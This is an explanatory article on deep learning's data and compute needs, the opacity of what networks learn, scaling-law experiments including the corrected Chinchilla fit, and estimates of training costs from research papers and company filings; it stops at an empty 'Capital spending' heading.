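# Deep learning's dependence on data and compute, and the difficulty of interpreting what it learns

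## What deep networks learn and why they are called opaque

Deep learning is a branch of machine learning that uses artificial neural networks with many layers. Since the early 2010s it has become the standard method for recognising images and speech, translating between languages and generating text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on it. The networks need very large amounts of data and computation to work well, so few organisations can build the best ones. A network stores what it learns as a long list of numbers that no person wrote and nobody can yet fully interpret.

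### From input to output

A network works only on numbers. A picture enters as the brightness values of its pixels. For text, the program splits the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. These numbers go to the first layer of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. The most common such function turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. For example, if a neuron has the weights 0.5 and −1, inputs of 4 and 1 give 2 − 1 = 1, so it outputs 1. Inputs of 4 and 3 give 2 − 3 = −1, so it outputs 0. The neuron's output is called its activation, and so is the whole list of numbers that a layer outputs for one input.

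The activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. Without the non-linear function, stacking layers would be pointless, because a chain of weighted sums is equivalent to a single weighted sum. The last layer's numbers are the network's output, such as scores for "cat" and "dog" or, in a language model, a probability for every token that could come next. To write a paragraph, the program repeatedly picks a token, adds it to the input and runs the network again.

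### How training sets the weights

The weights begin as random numbers, and training changes them step by step. For example, a network with a single weight, *w*, might output *w* times its input and be trained on an example in which the input 3 should give the output 9. If *w* starts at 2, the network outputs 6, and the error, measured as the square of the difference, is 9. Calculus shows that near *w* = 2 the error falls at a rate of 18 per unit increase in *w*. The training program therefore raises *w* by a small fraction of that rate, here one hundredth, to 2.18. The output is now 6.54 and the error about 6.05. After many such steps *w* settles near 3, and the network multiplies by three without anyone having programmed that rule.

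Real networks differ mainly in scale. Modern language models have tens or hundreds of billions of weights. Backpropagation, the standard method, works out the slope for each weight, starting from the error at the output and going back through the layers. The program then nudges all the weights together after each small batch of examples. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) summarize the result in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks: "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

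A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text, and the text itself supplies the right answer. Nobody has to label the examples by hand, so training sets can contain trillions of tokens. In a plain network, every weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a network with 10 billion weights performs roughly 20 billion operations to process one token. Training takes several times as many because it must also calculate the slopes. Researchers count these operations in FLOP (floating-point operations, or arithmetic on numbers with a decimal point) and call the total for a training run the model's training compute. Scaling laws are fitted formulas that relate a model's error to its size, its data and its training compute.

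Ordinary statistics also fits numbers to data, but the modeller usually decides beforehand what each number stands for, such as how far a spring stretches per unit of force. *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* argues that machine-learning models differ because they have no explicit representations of physical quantities, and their weights are too numerous for anyone to monitor as they change or inspect easily afterwards.

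### Features, and the argument over what they are

Researchers who looked inside image networks did, however, find recognisable structure. Barez and colleagues trace the modern work to Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus, who showed in 2014 that the early layers of an image network detected edges while deeper layers responded to more complex patterns. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues described curve detectors, which are neurons whose activation rises when a curved line at a particular angle appears in their patch of the picture. The training labels named only objects and animals, so the network presumably learned to detect curves because they helped it tell those apart.

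A curve is a feature of the input in the sense that matters here: a property that the network represents internally. The curve detector is a convenient example because one neuron does the job. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things that look unrelated to people, and so researchers usually define a feature as a direction rather than a neuron. The directions lie in activation space, which has one dimension for each neuron in a layer. On this view, which *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) adopts as a working assumption, a layer's activation *a* for an input *x* is a sum in which each feature contributes its own direction *v*, multiplied by a strength *f*:

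$$a(x) = f_1(x)\,v_1 + f_2(x)\,v_2 + \dots$$

Looking at a single neuron can be misleading when features correspond to directions across several neurons. For example, a layer might have two neurons, whose outputs can be negative, and represent two features: "curve", with the direction (0.8, 0.6), and "fur", with the direction (−0.6, 0.8). A picture with a curve of strength 10 and no fur gives the activations (8, 6). Adding fur of strength 10 changes them to (8, 6) + (−6, 8) = (2, 14). Someone watching only the first neuron would see its activation drop from 8 to 2 and might conclude that the curve had faded, though its strength hasn't changed. Projecting the activations onto the curve's direction recovers that strength: 2 × 0.8 + 14 × 0.6 = 10.

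*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) says that the position along such a direction shows how salient the feature is in the input, but warns that it does not always measure how much of the property is present. A layer can have only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions. Real layers have thousands of dimensions, while *Math for AI safety* (2026) puts the number of distinct concepts in the millions. The leading explanation for how they fit is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that the directions overlap slightly.

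Researchers disagree about whether features are directions. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds that the word "feature" is used for several different things, including directions, the entries of a dictionary that a second network learns, and the working parts of a circuit (a connected set of parts that carries out one computation). It attributes this inconsistency to real disagreement about the right level of analysis.

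Some features do not fit on a line. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects the counterexamples. Language models represent the days of the week on a circle, and the numbers in two-digit addition on a spiral. A circle takes up two dimensions, so a single direction cannot capture it. Such cases refute the strong claim that networks represent every feature as a direction, but they cannot refute the weak claim that networks represent some features this way. Lee and colleagues count this against the weak claim, since a defender can always reply that a counterexample is not one of those features.

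Whether a network appears to represent a feature linearly also depends on how the researcher describes the feature. Lee and colleagues recount a study of a small network that other researchers had trained on records of the board game Othello. A linear readout of its activations could distinguish black stones from white ones only 62 to 75% of the time, but the same kind of readout distinguished "my" stones from "your" stones with 99% accuracy. The network represented the board along directions, but not in the terms a spectator would have picked. Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim about such directions to name the model, the layer, the feature and the data.

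*The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) raises a separate problem with defining a feature as a direction in activation space. Two groups of inputs can lie along different directions in a middle layer even though the network's final output does not distinguish between them. The direction then marks a spurious feature, because the network separates the groups but never uses the distinction. The definition is still the best short one available, but it is a working assumption with known exceptions.

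### Three sources of opacity

A system is opaque when people with a reason to understand it cannot. Jenna Burrell, who studies technology and society, distinguished three sources of opacity in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016).

Secrecy is the simplest source of opacity. A company or a state hides how its system works to keep an advantage over competitors or to stop people from gaming it. This is the main subject of *The Black Box Society* (2015), in which the law professor Frank Pasquale examined credit scoring, search engines and finance. He uses "black box" to mean both a recording device that tracks people and a system whose workings are hidden from them, often through trade-secret law. Machine-learning researchers also call a network a black box when they can see every number in it, so the term does not always imply secrecy.

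Burrell's next source of opacity is a lack of technical skill. Reading and writing code takes specialist training, and someone without it would understand little of the code even if it were fully disclosed. Education and hiring an expert both help.

The remaining kind of opacity comes from the scale and form of the learned computation, and even experts cannot overcome it. One of Burrell's examples was a small network that reads handwritten digits. A person explaining how to recognise an 8 would mention loops and strokes. The network did not divide the task into steps like these, and inspecting its weights did not reveal any.

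Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and inspect, illustrate these distinctions. Publishing the weights ends secrecy about them, though the training data may well stay private. It doesn't help readers who lack the skill to study the weights, and skilled readers get several billion numbers with no explanation of what they do. Thomas Fel, a vision-model researcher interviewed in *A Beautiful Puzzle* (Lang, 2026), said he prefers "glass box" to "black box" for this reason: "We can see it, we just don't know what it means yet."

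Burrell's last source of opacity combines scale and form. In *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, Søgaard (2024) tries to separate their effects with a thought experiment that adds one property of deep networks at a time to a model everyone regards as transparent, such as a short decision tree (a set of nested if-then rules). Continuous numbers do not make the tree opaque, since people easily follow a rule such as "taller than six feet and older than 15". Non-linearity does not either, because if-then rules are already non-linear. Size does, because no reader could follow a tree with millions of nested rules. A simple word-counting classifier of film reviews would also become opaque if the reviews were long enough. People can understand the explanation "these eight words outweigh those four", but no one can hold in mind the same sentence with thousands of words on each side.

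Søgaard argues that a model's size is enough to stop experts from explaining why it gives a particular output for an input. Experts can still explain how the training data produced the parameters of a large word-counting model, because each parameter is a simple statistic computable from the data. Deep networks are also opaque in how training produces their parameters. If two identical copies of a network train on the same examples in a different order, their final weights will be due to different examples.

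But large networks may be easier to interpret than their number of weights suggests. Fel told Lang that he and his colleagues had compressed large vision models into small blocks that run repeatedly, without meaningful loss of performance. If that holds widely, the procedure inside a huge network could be much shorter than its list of weights, and size would be a less permanent obstacle than Søgaard's argument implies. Even a short procedure would still have to be put into readable form, which Fel considers an open problem.

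### Where cost and opacity meet

Larger networks cost more to train and have more parts to explain. According to Barez and colleagues, analysing large models takes much more time and resources, because the relevant computations may spread across many components and complex behaviour unfolds over long stretches of output. Most current methods for tracing a computation explain how the model produced one specific token. Spending more to get a more capable model therefore tends to produce one that is harder to study, and the work of explaining it may not carry over to its successor. On good days, Fel compares his field to comparative anatomy, where species differ but structural principles recur, but on bad days he thinks researchers must start again with every new model.

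The expense of deep learning also makes it harder for outsiders to interpret, because the few who can pay for the largest networks decide who may look inside them. When a company offers a model only over the internet, outsiders can only send inputs and read outputs. Barez and colleagues note that tests of behaviour can confirm that a model has a capability but cannot verify that it lacks one. Outsiders need internal access to investigate further, though access would not settle the matter by itself, since the same researchers say that explanations of a network's mechanisms are often incomplete. Open weights provide that access, but even a free download can require expensive hardware, because a model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes before it processes any input.

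### Kinds of evidence

Different kinds of research on deep networks answer different questions. A proof applies to all networks that meet its assumptions, and only to those. The theorems that Lee and colleagues review derive linear features only for a network's last layer, whereas experiments find them most clearly in the middle layers, and nobody has explained why. A toy network small enough for a person to check every weight can show that a mechanism is possible and how it would work, but not whether a model with billions of weights relies on it. A survey of researchers or companies records what they report about their budgets, access or opinions. Even if all the respondents were confident that they understood their models, the survey would not show that they did. Experiments on the same network can also answer different questions. A readout that recovers a feature from the activations,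 as in the Othello study, establishes that the information is there. Testing whether the network uses that information requires changing the activations and checking whether the output changes.

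## Scaling experiments on data and compute

Most of the evidence on how much data and computation a deep network needs comes from scaling experiments. Researchers train many models of different sizes on different amounts of text, record the final error of each and fit a curve to the results. They use the curve to estimate how well a much larger model would do before training it. The estimate matters because a developer can usually afford to train a model of the largest size only once, as Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*.

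The error in these experiments is the loss, the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of *e*⁻², or about 14%.

### From bigger models to more text

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models ranging from 768 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, mostly weights) to 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. The loss followed a power law in model size, data and compute, as long as the other two were plentiful. This means that each doubling cut the loss by a fixed percentage, about 5% in the case of parameters. The shape of the network hardly mattered. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48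 narrower layers.

Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about five times larger and train it on only twice as much text. Developers did build larger models, including GPT-3 (175 billion parameters), Gopher (280 billion) and MT-NLG (530 billion), but they trained each on only about 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revisited the question by training more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. In one set of runs, they trained models of various sizes at each of nine fixed compute budgets. Loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because a model that is too small cannot make good use of the text and one that is too large runs out of compute before it has trained on enough. They also traced the lowest loss that any model reached at each level of compute,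 and fitted a formula to all the final losses. The three methods roughly agreed that size and data should increase in equal proportion, so ten times the compute calls for about 3.2 times the parameters and 3.2 times the tokens. The best ratio was about 20 tokens per parameter, whereas GPT-3 and Gopher had between one and two, according to a comparison in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

To test the advice, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model a quarter of Gopher's size, with roughly the same compute. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0%. The extra text may not account for the whole gap, because this is a single comparison at large scale and Chinchilla also had a better optimiser (the procedure that turns slopes into weight changes).

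Hoffmann and colleagues attribute part of their disagreement with the earlier advice to the training schedule. Training steps usually get smaller towards the end of a run, and the loss drops as they do. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule length for all their models and took losses from partway through, when the steps were still large. Short runs therefore looked worse than they would have with schedules matched to their length. Many of the earlier models were also very small, and the trend bends slightly as models grow.

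### The formula and a worked example

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted has three terms:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) describes *E* as the loss that would remain however large the model and its training set, because the next word is often unpredictable. It describes the second term as the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third as the extra loss from having too little text. Running the network takes 2*N* operations per token, and working out the slopes takes twice as many, so training compute is about 6*ND*.

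The published constants were *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, *α* = 0.34 and *β* = 0.28. For Chinchilla they give

$$L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 \approx 1.94$$

at a cost of 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Giving the same model ten times the text takes ten times the compute and changes only the last term, which falls from 0.163 to 0.086. The loss drops to 1.86. In terms of probability, the typical next token goes from 14.4% to 15.6%. A further tenfold increase would take off only another 0.04, and no amount of text could bring a model of this size below 1.77.

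These constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original results from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart, and found that the formula with these constants fitted them badly. The confidence intervals were also so narrow that justifying them would have taken some 600,000 training runs. Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the fitting errors instead of adding them up, which made the fitting program stop too early, as one of their lead authors confirmed. Rounding the constants for publication made the fit even worse. The table applies both sets of constants to a model with 70 billion parameters.

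| Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Loss, constants of Hoffmann and colleagues | Loss, constants of Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.86 | 1.93 |
| 140 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 1.82 | 1.91 |

With the corrected constants, the first tenfold increase in text brings only a little over half the improvement. The correction also resolves a contradiction in the original work. For a given compute budget, the split is best when 1% more parameters and 1% more tokens would lower the loss equally. With the old constants, those gains for Chinchilla are 0.00028 from parameters and 0.00046 from tokens, which implies that it should have been smaller and trained on more text, at about 70 tokens per parameter. With the new constants, both gains are about 0.00028, so Chinchilla was close to the best split, and the formula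 agrees with the ratio of 20 from the other methods. The estimate of *E* rose from 1.69 to 1.82, which is a reason not to treat either number as a measurement of how predictable language is.

A ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is best only when the goal is the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. Developers also pay to run the model after training, and small models are cheaper to run, so developers often train them on much more text than the ratio suggests. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) gives a figure of about 2,000 tokens per parameter.

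### When fresh text runs short

*Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (2025) puts the total stock of high-quality human text at about 4 × 10¹⁴ tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, one pass over this stock would train a model with 20 trillion parameters and take about 80,000 times Chinchilla's compute. At 2,000 tokens per parameter, it would train a model with 200 billion parameters. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that each year web text increases by 3% while the compute used for pre-training, the initial training on general text, quadruples.

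Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, forecast when training sets will be as large as the stock of public human-written text. The current version puts this between 2026 and 2032 if trends continue, or slightly earlier if developers train well past the compute-optimal ratio. The forecast has changed since 2023, when Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, cited it as predicting that high-quality English text would run out by 2024 and asked what developers could do then.

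The obvious answer is to read the same text again. Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models to find out how much this helps. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that read 44 billion tokens four times ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that read 178 billion different tokens once. They summarised their results by replacing *D* in the formula with an effective amount of data:

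$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)$$

*U* is the number of unique tokens, *R* is the number of passes after the first, and *R*\* is a fitted constant of about 15. Four passes are then worth 3.7 times as much as one, sixteen passes are worth about 10.5 times as much, and no number of passes is worth more than 16 times as much.

Under this formula repetition never raises the loss, but Muennighoff and colleagues saw it rise in some of their own runs. The cause is overfitting, in which a network learns peculiarities of its training text that do not carry over to new text. Lovelace and colleagues went back to counting repeated tokens in full and added a penalty for overfitting. In its simplest form the penalty is proportional to *R* × *N*/*U*, so it grows with the number of extra passes and with the size of the model relative to its unique text. To test this, they trained the models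 that were optimal under each formula. With 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the optimum was 950 million parameters and seven passes under Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, and 2.2 billion parameters and three passes under a fuller version of the new one. The larger model did better, with a perplexity (*e* raised to the power of the loss) of 17.73 against 19.34.

Studies disagree about repetition partly because they held different things constant. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared repeated runs both with a single pass over the same text and with fresh text at equal compute. On a second pass, a token was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half after four or five passes in runs of up to 20 tokens per parameter, but only after about ten passes in runs of 300 tokens per parameter. The best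 number of passes dropped from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion when the corpus stayed the same, but barely changed when the unique text grew with the model. Replaying one chunk several times before moving to the next raised the loss substantially, even with identical token counts.

A better training method can extend these limits. Kim and colleagues fixed the corpus at 200 million tokens and placed no limit on compute. With standard methods, too many passes over the corpus raised the loss, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They then increased weight decay, which limits overfitting by pulling the weights towards zero during training, to about 30 times its usual strength for the largest models. With this change, every increase in size lowered the loss. Averaging the predictions of separately trained models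 lowered it further, and three models of 300 million parameters achieved a lower loss than they projected for a single infinitely large one. They estimate that standard methods would need 5.17 times as much text to match their best combination. The exact saving is uncertain because the estimate extends curves to infinity from models of at most 1.4 billion parameters, but the experiments leave little doubt that standard training uses text inefficiently.

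Other material can replace some of the missing text. Muennighoff and colleagues found that mixing in Python code could double the effective number of tokens, even when they tested only on natural-language tasks. Villalobos and colleagues also list synthetic data, or model-generated text, as a way to keep scaling. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* argues that such text lacks the linguistic diversity of human writing, which makes it less useful for training general-purpose models.

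Reinforcement learning is a newer use of compute that needs less human text. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Someone still has to supply the tasks and a reliable way of scoring them. The formulas above do not cover this kind of training, because they predict loss on text and cannot be used to convert a change in loss into a change in task score.

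### Algorithmic efficiency and human learners

Better methods reduce the compute or data needed to reach a given loss, and researchers call this saving algorithmic efficiency. Its size depends heavily on which older model is used for comparison. By the corrected formula, a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter could match GPT-3's loss with about 60% of the compute, Gopher's with half and MT-NLG's with a third. The improvement in method is the same each time, but it saves more when the older model was further from the best split between parameters and data. Yearly rates of progress calculated from these comparisons would therefore differ.

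The estimated saving also depends on the type of text and on which resource is measured. Kim and colleagues' estimate of a 5.17-fold saving was for general web text. When they continued training an existing model on mathematical text, repeated passes and averaging gave a 17.5-fold saving. Both are savings in data that required more compute, so the same methods could appear less efficient in a study that measured only compute.

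People learn language from far fewer words. Someone who heard 20,000 words a day for 20 years would hear 146 million. At 1.4 tokens per word, the ratio Kaplan and colleagues measured in their web text, that is about 200 million tokens, the size of the corpus in Kim and colleagues' experiments. Chinchilla was trained on about 7,000 times as many. The comparison is rough, because a person also sees, handles objects and gets replies when they speak, while Chinchilla's text covered law, chemistry and much else that few people pick up from conversation. Still, people show that some learners can master a language from that many words.

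### What the curves leave open

A fitted curve predicts the average loss over all tokens, but an important ability may hardly affect that average. For example, suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a sum. If a model learned arithmetic and raised its probability for those answers from 1% to 90%, its average loss would fall by only 0.0045. That is about a tenth of the reduction Chinchilla would get from ten times as much text under the corrected constants. Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth improvements in loss may hide what look like qualitative changes in ability. A model with a better average can also do worse in particular subjects. Chinchilla beat Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects but did worse in college mathematics, scoring 32% to Gopher's 37%.

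A good fit also does not guarantee that a trend will continue. Kaplan and colleagues noticed that two of their power laws would eventually contradict each other. At around 10¹² parameters and 10¹² tokens, give or take a factor of ten, the law for compute predicted a lower loss than the law for data allowed, so at least one of them had to fail by that scale.

The curves also do not explain why networks need so much data. Zhao (2026) cautions in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a scaling law may summarise behaviour without giving a complete causal mechanism, and researchers are still debating possible causes, including superposition. The exponent *β*, which sets how quickly the data term shrinks as text is added, describes one family of networks trained in one way. Hoffmann and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.28, noted that one half is theoretically possible when each example is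 used only once, and urged others to find methods that raise it. With an exponent of one half, ten times the text would divide the data term by 3.2 instead of 1.9.

Changing what the network learns to do may also help. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) compares how much standard next-token models and diffusion models, which learn to restore corrupted text, gain from repeated data. It reports that diffusion models performed better when data was scarce.

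## What data and compute cost

Few developers publish what they paid to train a model, so most of the available figures are outsiders' estimates. These estimates usually start from chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran. Cost estimates for the same training run can differ by a factor of ten, depending on the price assumed for a chip-hour.

### Pricing a training run

The simplest method of estimating the cost of a training run multiplies its chip-hours by the rent that cloud companies charge. A run on 1,000 chips for 90 days takes 2.16 million chip-hours, which cost about $4.3 million at $2 each. But the largest developers usually own their chips or rent them at private rates, so public rents tend to overstate their costs. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) therefore also calculates amortisation, the value that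 the hardware loses during a run.

Chips lose value because newer ones do more computation for the same money. Cottier and colleagues assumed that a chip keeps about 72% of its value after a year, and approximated the cost of a run as

$$\text{amortised cost} \approx V \times \frac{H}{8760} \times 0.32$$

*V* is the value of one chip when the run starts, *H* is the number of chip-hours and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. The 0.32 is the yearly rate at which a chip initially loses value. The loss slows as the value falls, so it totals only 28% over a full year. If each chip in the example is worth $30,000, including its share of the server and the network, the run uses up about $2.4 million of hardware. Buying the 1,000 chips would cost $30 million.

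Electricity for the run would cost about $116,000, a twentieth of the hardware cost. This assumes that each chip is rated at 700 watts and draws 80% of that on average, that cooling and power distribution add a fifth to the chips' consumption, and that electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

Staff costs are harder to estimate. Cottier and colleagues multiplied three uncertain numbers: the count of contributors named on a model's paper, the share of working time each spent on it, which they assumed was typically a fifth for most models, and pay, which had a median of $330,000 a year, including company shares.

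### From GPT-4 to the models of 2026

*How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024) summarizes a study whose researchers included several from Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI. The study covers up to 45 models, each among the ten with the most training compute when it was released. The hardware and energy cost of the final training run, which produces the released model, had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. GPT-4's run was the most expensive, at $40 million. Estimates based on cloud rental prices showed almost the same growth rate, but the costs were about twice as high. The machines used to train GPT-4 cost about $800 million to buy, which is a better guide to how much money a newcomer would have needed to raise.

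For GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B, the researchers also estimated the cost of experiments and staff. Hardware made up 47 to 67% of the development cost, staff 29 to 49% and energy 2 to 6%. A later version of the paper covers 41 models and lowers the top estimate for hardware's share to 64%, but the growth rate is the same.

At that rate, the most expensive training run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. This projection is based on models released before 2024, and the uncertainty in the growth rate alone makes it imprecise. Starting from GPT-4's cost, the low end of the growth rate's 90% interval (2.0-fold a year) gives about $560 million, and the high end (2.9-fold) gives about $2.3 billion.

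Estimates for newer models are less complete. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that OpenAI spent about $500 million in total on final training runs in 2024, including the one for GPT-4.5. For Hailuo 02, a video model that the Chinese company MiniMax released in 2025, they estimated $18 million, with a 90% interval from $5 million to $51 million.

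When a developer reveals enough to calculate training compute but not chip-hours, Denain and Wu convert FLOP into dollars. They divide the FLOP by the chip's top speed and by the fraction of that speed it achieves in practice, then multiply the resulting hours by an hourly rental price. Chinchilla's 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP would take about 660,000 hours on the Nvidia H800 chips they assume, at a quarter of top speed, and cost $1.3 million at $2 an hour. Within the ranges they consider plausible for ordinary training (15 to 35% of top speed, $1.50 to $3 an hour), the cost could be from $0.7 million to $3.3 million. The cost of reinforcement learning is even harder to estimate. They assume 5 to 20% of top speed for it in their main text and 1 to 10% in their appendix, a difference that could change the cost severalfold.

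Company accounts do not show what each of the leading closed models of 2026 cost. Anthropic, which makes Claude, runs its chips as a single pool and does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving users, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Any cost figure for one of its recent models therefore depends on an outsider's assumptions about chip-hours.

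### What the DeepSeek-V3 figure includes

The best-known low price is the $5.6 million usually quoted for DeepSeek-V3, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It comes from a rental calculation:

$$2.79 \text{ million GPU-hours} \times \$2 \text{ per hour} \approx \$5.6 \text{ million}$$

A GPU is the type of chip that most developers train on. The $2 is an assumed rent, and Denain and Wu's range of $1.50 to $3 would give between $4.2 million and $8.4 million. Either way, the sum prices only the chip time of the training that produced the released model. It leaves out:

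- earlier experiments and failed runs
- salaries
- collecting and cleaning the data, and any payment to the people who wrote it
- buying the machines, since it assumes someone else owns them and rents them out
- running the model for users afterwards.

The quoted figure excludes the price of buying the GPUs, which matters most to someone who cannot rent them. Finishing 2.79 million GPU-hours in 60 days takes about 1,940 GPUs running continuously. At $30,000 each, they would cost $58 million, ten times the quoted figure.

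Comparing DeepSeek's $5.6 million with GPT-4's $40 million is also misleading, because the first figure is a rental price and the second is an estimate based on amortised hardware and energy. A rental price for GPT-4 would probably be higher, so these figures probably understate the gap. But DeepSeek trained later, on newer chips and with better methods, so the gap does not measure how much of OpenAI's spending was avoidable.

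### The research behind a final run

Before a final training run, developers test ideas on smaller models, generate synthetic data and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu estimated what share of research compute spending goes to this work. They used figures from two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their research compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs for the models each company released, assuming a three-month lag between spending and release, and compared the results with an earlier Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI.

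| Company | Period | Research compute | Share spent on final runs | Final runs (share × total) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | Oct 2024 to Sept 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

These shares imply that total research compute cost between four and ten times as much as the final runs. The exact ratios are less certain than the general pattern. Z.ai's total covers only services it bought from other companies, so its true share may be lower, and MiniMax's share depends heavily on the rough estimate for Hailuo. The shares also measure spending, and experiments account for a smaller share of the operations performed because they leave chips idle more often.

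Cottier and colleagues had assumed a much smaller multiple, with total compute between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final run. They tried to count the compute used to develop one model, while Denain and Wu divided a company's total research spending by the number of models it released, so their estimate includes basic research and abandoned projects.

Both multiples are useful for budgeting. Suppose a laboratory sets aside $5.6 million to build a model like DeepSeek-V3. By Cottier and colleagues' multiple, the compute for developing that one model would cost $7 million to $22 million. If staff made up 29 to 49% of the total cost, the total would be about $9 million to $44 million. A laboratory supporting a research programme in the proportions Denain and Wu found would need $25 million to $58 million for compute alone.

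A laboratory that copies a known design may need less compute, because it can skip experiments whose results others have published. It can also train on a leading model's outputs. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of doing this through more than 13 million exchanges with Claude. If so, companies behind the frontier should spend a larger share of their compute budgets on final runs. MiniMax's figures fit that prediction but Z.ai's do not, and Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion from three companies.

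### Training and serving in company accounts

Company accounts cover more recent spending and do not depend on guesses about chip speed. Zitron (2026) published figures from OpenAI's audited accounts in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. Research and development cost $19.18 billion in 2025, of which $10.59 billion went to Microsoft, OpenAI's cloud supplier. Zitron thinks the Microsoft payment most likely covered training. Some of it surely did, but Denain and Wu's results suggest that most of it went to experiments. If final training runs still took 9.6% of research compute, as in 2024, they would account for about $1 billion of the payment, spread over every model OpenAI released.

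Anthropic's accounts became public in October 2026, when it filed to sell shares on the stock market. The table compares research with serving (running finished models for users).

| Company and period | Training and research | Serving users |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 (payments to Microsoft only) | $10.59 billion | $6.05 billion |
| Anthropic, January to June 2026 | at least $5.93 billion | at most $3.02 billion |
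| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million |

The Anthropic row relies on estimates by Tom's Hardware. The filing lists $8.95 billion for all compute, including $2.38 billion for serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimated that free access to Claude cost at most $640 million and assigned the rest to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. The figures for the Chinese companies are Epoch AI's readings of their prospectuses. They don't fully match the previous table, since MiniMax cannot have spent $142 million in three quarters and $141 million in four under the same definition.

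In every row, research costs more than serving. In early 2026 OpenAI expected this to continue, projecting that it would spend $665 billion on training and running models, nearly $440 billion of it on training, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*. Training and running models are not sharply separate, though, because reinforcement learning consists largely of running a model to generate attempts at tasks, which uses chips in much the same way as answering customers.

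Company accounts also make it possible to check earlier estimates. Epoch AI had used press reports to estimate Anthropic's 2025 compute costs at $6.8 billion and its total expenses at $9.7 billion. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* gives the prospectus figures as $7.33 billion and $12.65 billion. The compute estimate was 7% too low. The estimate of total expenses was almost a quarter too low, perhaps partly because it was based on a measure of losses that excludes depreciation.

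Net losses are a poor measure of what AI costs. Anthropic lost $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, but Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* attributes $72.4 billion of this to notes that investors can exchange for shares. The notes rose in value as Anthropic did, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss, so very little of the total was money spent on chips.

Even if a company's accounts were perfect, its total spending would be a poor estimate of the minimum cost of reaching the same capability. Some of the money went to idle chip time, failed experiments, and scarce capacity bought in a hurry. The Decoder reports that OpenAI paid more for extra computing power in 2025 because demand had exceeded its expectations. A later developer can also spend less by using cheaper chips and more efficient training methods.

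### Capital spending

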